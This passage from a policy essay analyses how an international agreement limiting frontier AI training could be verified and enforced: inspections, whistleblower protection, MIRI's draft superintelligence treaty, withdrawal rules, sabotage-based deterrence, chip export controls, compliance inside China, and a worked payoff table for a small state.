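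The absence of an alarm is reassuring, but it never proves that a state is complying. In the original example, there is still about a 1 percent chance that a state that triggers no alarm is cheating. The negotiators of 1963 faced the same doubt, and a government that opposes an agreement can always argue that 1 percent is too high.

### Letting inspectors in without giving away secrets

An inspector who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see how a rival's best laboratory works. Daley describes how this can lead to a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it can also speed up this cycle by helping them infer secrets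 from harmless-looking data, such as records of when a country's chips break down.

One remedy, proposed by Baker and colleagues, is to run tests in small computing centres that both sides help to secure. The inspecting side would provide the computers and make sure they ran the agreed tests. The inspected side would supervise their use and limit what information came out, perhaps to a pass or fail. One such result reveals very little, but thousands of carefully chosen tests could reveal much more. Daley therefore wants experts to measure how much these systems leak under repeated testing before governments rely on them.

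He also wants states to test the equipment together before they negotiate, so that they have an agreed record of what it can detect. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with unofficial ones.

The location of a data centre is also sensitive, because an enemy could bomb it. Baker and colleagues consider this risk manageable and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But both countries could retaliate against an attack. A weaker state asked to list its data centres would probably think first of Iran's nuclear sites, which had been inspected before they were bombed.

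Challenge inspections can reach sites that a state has not listed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right, according to Scher, so it is hard to know how well such inspections would work for AI. Scher suggests having an international judge, whom the host country has accepted in advance, approve each search. This would offer some protection against searches meant for spying, but a slow judge, or one sympathetic to the host, could give a cheating state time to prepare.

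### Protecting whistleblowers

The best evidence of a project with no declared buildings and few chips may come from someone who works there, but it can take years to emerge. The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to about 65,000 staff, yet roughly 17 years passed between its expansion and Vladimir Pasechnik's defection in 1989. That is one decisive defector in at most about a million person-years of work.

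The rate is closer to one defector per 8,000 person-years if we count only staff who were cleared to know the programme's purpose, and assume their share was the same everywhere as at the Vector institute. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 fully informed staff would produce a defector about every eight years. This is a very rough calculation from a single case, and the Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave. Still, it makes MIRI's confidence about tens of thousands of sites look optimistic for a closed state, unless other governments give potential whistleblowers much better reasons to come forward.

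Scher proposes anonymous reporting channels, large rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The rewards are modelled on an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that the authorities collect and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement would need another source of money, because a state caught cheating might never pay a fine. Its informants would also be in more danger than fraud informants, who mainly need protection from an employer. A government can charge someone who exposes a secret state project with treason and arrest their relatives, so asylum for the family is at least as important as the money.

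Rewards also attract false claims, and a spoiler could send a fake defector to discredit the system. Paying only after inspectors have confirmed the story would discourage people who just want money, but would do little to stop a hostile intelligence service. Inspectors would need documents or details they could check against other sources without revealing who had talked, which is difficult if only a few people knew.

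Scher adds an easy measure that governments could take immediately. National leaders could publicly state that working on a forbidden project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it, much as the director of the CIA told his staff in 1973 to report any activity outside the agency's charter. Even if a leader made this statement while intending to cheat, the project's scientists would have heard from their own government that the work was a crime, and some of them might be more willing to report it.

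## Holding an AI agreement together when some states stay outside

Inspectors need a government's permission to enter its data centres, and a state that has not signed an AI agreement has not given that permission. Such a state could train the systems that members had given up, or host companies that wanted to. The most detailed plan for this problem is MIRI's draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

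### The proposed superintelligence treaty

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the computation used in training. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for some near-leading models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Members would also ban research that makes training much more efficient.

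Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to go into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the level that requires approval, but two years to reach the banned level.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. They could admit other countries to the council later, but until then amendments would take effect without anyone else's vote. This arrangement gives the two countries that do most frontier AI work a reason to join, but other countries could object to it much as non-aligned states object to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

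### What outsiders would lose

States outside the treaty would lose their supply of AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell them chips or chipmaking equipment, but would normally approve chip sales to one another. Equipment sales would need the council's unanimous approval even between members, because a chip lasts a few years while a factory can make chips for much longer. Without this rule, a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. The plan resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders, with the added advantage that chips wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would lose value every year without anyone having to enter the country.

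The plan depends on Taiwan's chip factories, but Taiwan could not easily sign, because China claims it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's existing arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The reward for joining would be continued use of AI chips, as long as inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Poorer members would get technical help, and richer members would pay part of poorer members' monitoring costs. States outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips in members' data centres, although members could end this later. Renting would let ordinary users in those states keep access to computing, but it would also make joining less valuable.

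In a separate post on non-members, MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. Without such bans, companies that avoided the costs of safety and monitoring could undercut companies that paid them.

Members would also have to stop their own people from helping forbidden research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban is broad because the work can easily be split between countries. A company in one country might employ someone in a second who operates chips in a third, and the draft would make each member responsible for its part.

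### How outsiders could weaken the treaty

An outside country could do a lot of damage without building superintelligence itself. Researchers might move there, and the number capable of leading frontier work may be small. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who headed an Amazon AI laboratory in 2025 and said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. If he is roughly right, fifteen emigrants would be a tenth of the group. The treaty's members would offer former AI developers paid work on safer research and threaten to arrest those who carried on abroad. The job offers would probably work better, since a researcher who has settled in a friendly country may never face arrest.

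Outsiders could also keep improving algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and a member could then train it without reporting it. MIRI thinks a rogue state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. But if researchers in several outside countries published their results, the coalition's advantage over all of those countries would shrink at once.

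The post also describes less direct effects. Companies in member countries might lobby their governments against taking part, because competitors elsewhere would have lower costs. Companies in outside countries would have even more reason to lobby, since they would keep the profits from coming close to superintelligence but would not pay for a catastrophe. Monitoring outsiders is expensive, especially early on, when there are many of them and few members to share the work. That cost could put off small countries. And if one state tried to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it, members with their own chips might abandon the treaty and race too.

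Most of this would not make a country a spoiler. A government that admits foreign researchers or wants cheap AI services does not necessarily want the treaty to fail. The clearest spoiler on the list is a member that secretly moves forbidden research to a country outside the treaty, because it can then deny responsibility while its rivals keep to the limits.

### From inspections to force

If a member suspects a hidden project, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. In the meantime, the inspectors can search people and vehicles leaving the site. The council could order up to 20 such inspections a year in any one country.

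The council's consensus rule is the weakness, because it would let the United States or China veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both governments run their own verification programmes and see everything the treaty's technical body collects. Still, the short-notice inspections would work best against smaller members, which are the least likely to have a frontier project to hide. States outside the treaty would have no duty to let inspectors in.

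The draft deals with outsiders and serious violators through what it calls Protective Actions. Members would normally start with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage a project's computers, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The attacking state would have to announce its targets and its conditions for stopping, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

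The council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Consensus is a problem here too, because an American or Chinese government that had launched the attack could block a finding against itself. And a country that never signed has made no promise about retaliation. Scher and colleagues argue that states will use force against a project they consider deadly with or without a treaty's permission, so it is better to set out the conditions in advance. That is reasonable between members, but it would do little to reassure a country outside the agreement.

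### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving. During that time, it would have to put its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under the council's control or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still be subject to sabotage and force. The rule is meant to protect the remaining members by preventing any country from using its membership to collect chips and then leaving with them.

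Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal because he worries about members staying in the treaty too long. In his scenario, an outside country that used to be far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, while the fastest planned at gigawatt scale would take twelve. If members had to give twelve months' notice and the outsider finished building in four, it would have eight months to train models before any member could legally respond.

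The proposals differ mainly in what they assume about enforcement. Scher and colleagues expect members to be able to keep chips from outsiders and stop a dangerous project, so no member should need to leave quickly. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's progress. If no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

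Neither notice period would stop a state determined to break out. North Korea announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day's notice. A state that stopped cooperating on the first day of a twelve-month notice period would still have its chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and mention some stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. These locks would work without the departing state's cooperation, but each licensing country, including any that became a spoiler, could also use them to shut down an honest state's computers.

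A spoiler can also exploit the end of an agreement. Finke proposes a five-year term, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation works out when governments could safely relax the limits. Companies might use the last months to prepare for a race. He considers relaxing the limits only if AI has caused no serious incidents, but points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

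### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage without a treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive, proposed a system of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this system, if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals respond with preventive sabotage. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare it to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

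The argument for deterrence by sabotage is that a state with a decisive lead in AI could dominate the others, so they would rather damage its project than let it finish. Data centres are large and vulnerable, and every government knows this, so a state that expects sabotage has little reason to seek such a lead. This deterrence does not require any state to sign an agreement, so a spoiler cannot block it with a veto or escape it by withdrawing.

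Holding an AI agreement together when some states stay outside requires each government to know what its rivals are doing, and a bid for AI dominance is much harder to see than a nuclear attack. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear verification uses physical measurements, and that AI has no equivalent measurements that could reveal a harmful outcome before it happens.

The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) give several reasons why this uncertainty is dangerous. Sarah Kreps expects the risk of miscalculation to be greatest while states are unsure how far their rivals have got. Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

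False accusations make this worse. In the previous section's example, most alarms were false even before anyone planted evidence, so a government that attacked after every alarm would hit more honest states than cheats. A third country could exploit this by forging signs of a secret project so that two rivals damage each other.

Escalation is the other main risk. James Fearon, also writing in the collection, argues that even very advanced AI would not free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. Bombing data centres in China or the United States would therefore remain extremely dangerous. A covert cyberattack is less likely to start a war, but Mueller points out that nobody can threaten to punish an attacker they cannot identify. Secrecy also weakens the deterrent, because a state whose chips keep failing may blame a manufacturer or the wrong rival and never learn that it was supposed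 to stop.

A government that expected sabotage would also hide its data centres and strengthen their defences. The MIRI treaty would instead gather chips in declared places, partly because they are easier to disable there. A policy of sabotage therefore conflicts with the treaty. A treaty can keep the threat of force in reserve, but the more often members use force, the less willing other states will be to declare their chips.

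### Chip supply as leverage in late 2026

Denying chips to states outside an agreement works only if they cannot make, smuggle or rent enough computing power. China could do some of each, and it is the most important case because the agreement also depends on its participation.

Chinese companies make AI chips, but little reliable public evidence shows how far behind they are. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they were probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne. He also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it may buy with a licence, because it was building its own supply. The United States had made those sales easier in January by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). If China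 hardly buys H200s, a threat to cut them off would now achieve little. But if Bessent is right about the technical gap, access to better chips could still be a valuable reward.

Smuggling weakens the leverage further. If one percent of the smuggled computing power in Epoch AI's central estimate for China ran as a single cluster, it could reach the level of training the treaty bans in under two days. Members would have to find nearly all of the smuggled chips, which they could not do in China without China's help.

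A third route is to rent time on chips that someone else owns. In May 2026 the Commerce Department reminded companies that they need a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms even outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that the concern was whether Chinese AI companies had obtained such chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. But Chinese companies could still rent them. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out chips in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Tang, 2026).

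The American rule of 16 November is meant to close this route. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that suppliers now need a licence for any data centre above a certain size, anywhere in the world, that serves Chinese companies. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but US-headquartered companies are exempt if they report monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

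The American size limit is 12 million units of a standard measure of chip performance, or about 760 H100s by Scher and colleagues' conversion. That is nearly 50 times the cluster size that their treaty would leave unmonitored. A data centre just below the American limit could reach the treaty's banned level of training in about 15 days. Governments therefore could not simply turn today's export controls into the treaty's monitoring system. This does not make the American limit a bad rule, because its purpose is to slow China down rather than to halt AI everywhere.

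American policy also keeps changing. The Biden administration issued a worldwide rule on chip exports that the government never enforced, and the next administration formally scrapped it in November. Over the same year, the government eased sales to China and then restricted rented computing. Without a steadier policy, states would wait for the next reversal instead of joining a treaty meant to last for decades.

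Denying a state chips does not take away models that companies have already published. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, have released some of the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The draft would let people keep using such models but would limit further training of each one to 10²³ operations. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach that limit in about ten weeks and might go past it unnoticed. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement becomes less reliable as AI systems do more of the research.

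### Could a coalition do without China?

MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a pause by both countries would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two enforced it worldwide. Stedman's "departing train" strategy, going ahead without the spoiler, is therefore not an option if the spoiler is China or the United States. It might work against almost any other country, since MIRI expects that no outsider could make state-of-the-art chips if China, the United States and their close allies all cooperated.

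Current American controls aim to keep chips from China, while the proposed treaty would have China help keep them from others. China could in principle move into that role, and continued access to chips could be part of the bargain. But every year of controls gives China more reason to build a chip supply that no partner can cut off, and a self-sufficient China would lose less by leaving the treaty.

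The United States would also lose its lead under the draft, a drawback Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that racing to superintelligence is worse, because no government should accept even a 10 percent chance of human extinction. This will persuade someone who believes the risk is about that high, especially if the lead is only six months, but not someone who thinks the risk is negligible and expects six months of advanced AI to decide the balance of power. Bessent's defence of the American lead suggests that at least part of the present administration is closer to the second view.

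### How the treaty could fail inside China

Even if the Chinese government fully intended to comply with an agreement, it might fail to make everyone in China do so. Many Western proposals rely on independent regulators who can shut down a project even when powerful officials want it to continue. Chinese regulators answer to the state and the Communist Party, and they tend to enforce rules in campaigns that follow political priorities. A regulator under pressure might at first overlook an underreported training run and later protect a frontier project.

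Local officials are another weak point, because their careers depend heavily on growth and investment. During the 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed the local governments. Officials in a province with a successful AI company could be tempted to delay inspectors or help write a flattering safety report.

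Companies could also cheat on their own initiative. The shopping company Pinduoduo built apps that exploited flaws in the Android operating system to collect users' data, and its internal controls failed to stop this. An AI company might split a large project into training runs that each stayed below the limit, then merge the results.

One weakness of the MIRI draft is that it would treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A cover-up by one city could therefore expose China to the same response as a secret national programme, even if Beijing knew nothing about it. A better rule would give the national government a short time to stop the work and let inspectors confirm it. China's civil nuclear industry offers some encouragement, because international inspectors work there alongside state agencies that are technically competent, though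 not independent of the Party. The treaty's plan to station foreign inspectors at large clusters would also help, because their reports would not have to pass through local officials.

None of these problems is unique to China. American companies also have strong reasons to look for loopholes, and their lobbying could stop the United States from joining. But inspectors may need to watch local governments more closely in China and companies' political influence more closely in the United States.

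### A small state's choice

A country with a few thousand AI chips, several foreign customers and no frontier company could join the treaty, stay out but do only permitted work, or stay out and host projects that members have banned. The November rule has already put countries such as Malaysia in a somewhat similar position, although it offers them no treaty to join.

The figures below are invented. Ordinary AI computing is worth 10 units a year to the country if it can replace its chips and 4 if it cannot. Membership costs 3 units in monitoring, or 1 if richer members help. Import bans cost an outsider 2. Foreign companies will pay 20 to have banned work done there, and the penalty for hosting it is 30. The chance of that penalty, taken from the first section's table, is 0.576 without interference and 0.288 if a powerful state uses its veto to protect the host.

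| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 10 − 3 | 7 |
| Join with help on costs | 10 − 1 | 9 |
| Stay out, permitted work only | 4 − 2 | 2 |
| Stay out and host banned work | 4 − 2 + 20 − 0.576 × 30 | 4.7 |
| The same, with a powerful protector | 4 − 2 + 20 − 0.288 × 30 | 13.4 |

Without a protector, the country does best by joining. With one, hosting is worth almost twice as much as joining, and help with monitoring costs does not change the decision. Joining would become the better choice only if the members raised the penalty above 52, or above 45 if they also helped with monitoring costs.

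Cutting off the country's chips could work even if nobody dared to punish it. Foreign companies pay 20 because the country has computing power to offer. If ageing chips reduced that to 10, hosting would be worth only 3.4 even with a protector, and joining would be the better choice again. Unlike penalties, cutting off chips does not depend on other governments believing an accusation or voting to act on it. It does depend on the protector not supplying chips itself, which is another reason the treaty needs both China and the United States.

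The country might also join and secretly host banned work. That would bring in 27 before any penalty, but a member that got caught would lose the 7 from membership and incur the 30 penalty. At a 0.576 chance of punishment, secret hosting is worth 5.7, slightly less than honest membership. A small fall in the chance of detection would make secret hosting the better option, so inspections inside member countries are still needed even with chip denial.

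Coercion can also turn a hold-out into a spoiler. With no treaty, the country would get 10 from ordinary computing. Under the treaty, a member loses 3 of that, or 1 with help, while a peaceful outsider loses 8. The outsider therefore has much more to gain if the treaty collapses, and the threat of sabotage or air strikes would increase that gain. MIRI proposes making membership attractive enough that few countries stay out, and the figures support spending money on this. Harsher penalties may persuade a hesitant country to join, but they give a country that still refuses a stronger reason to undermine the treaty.
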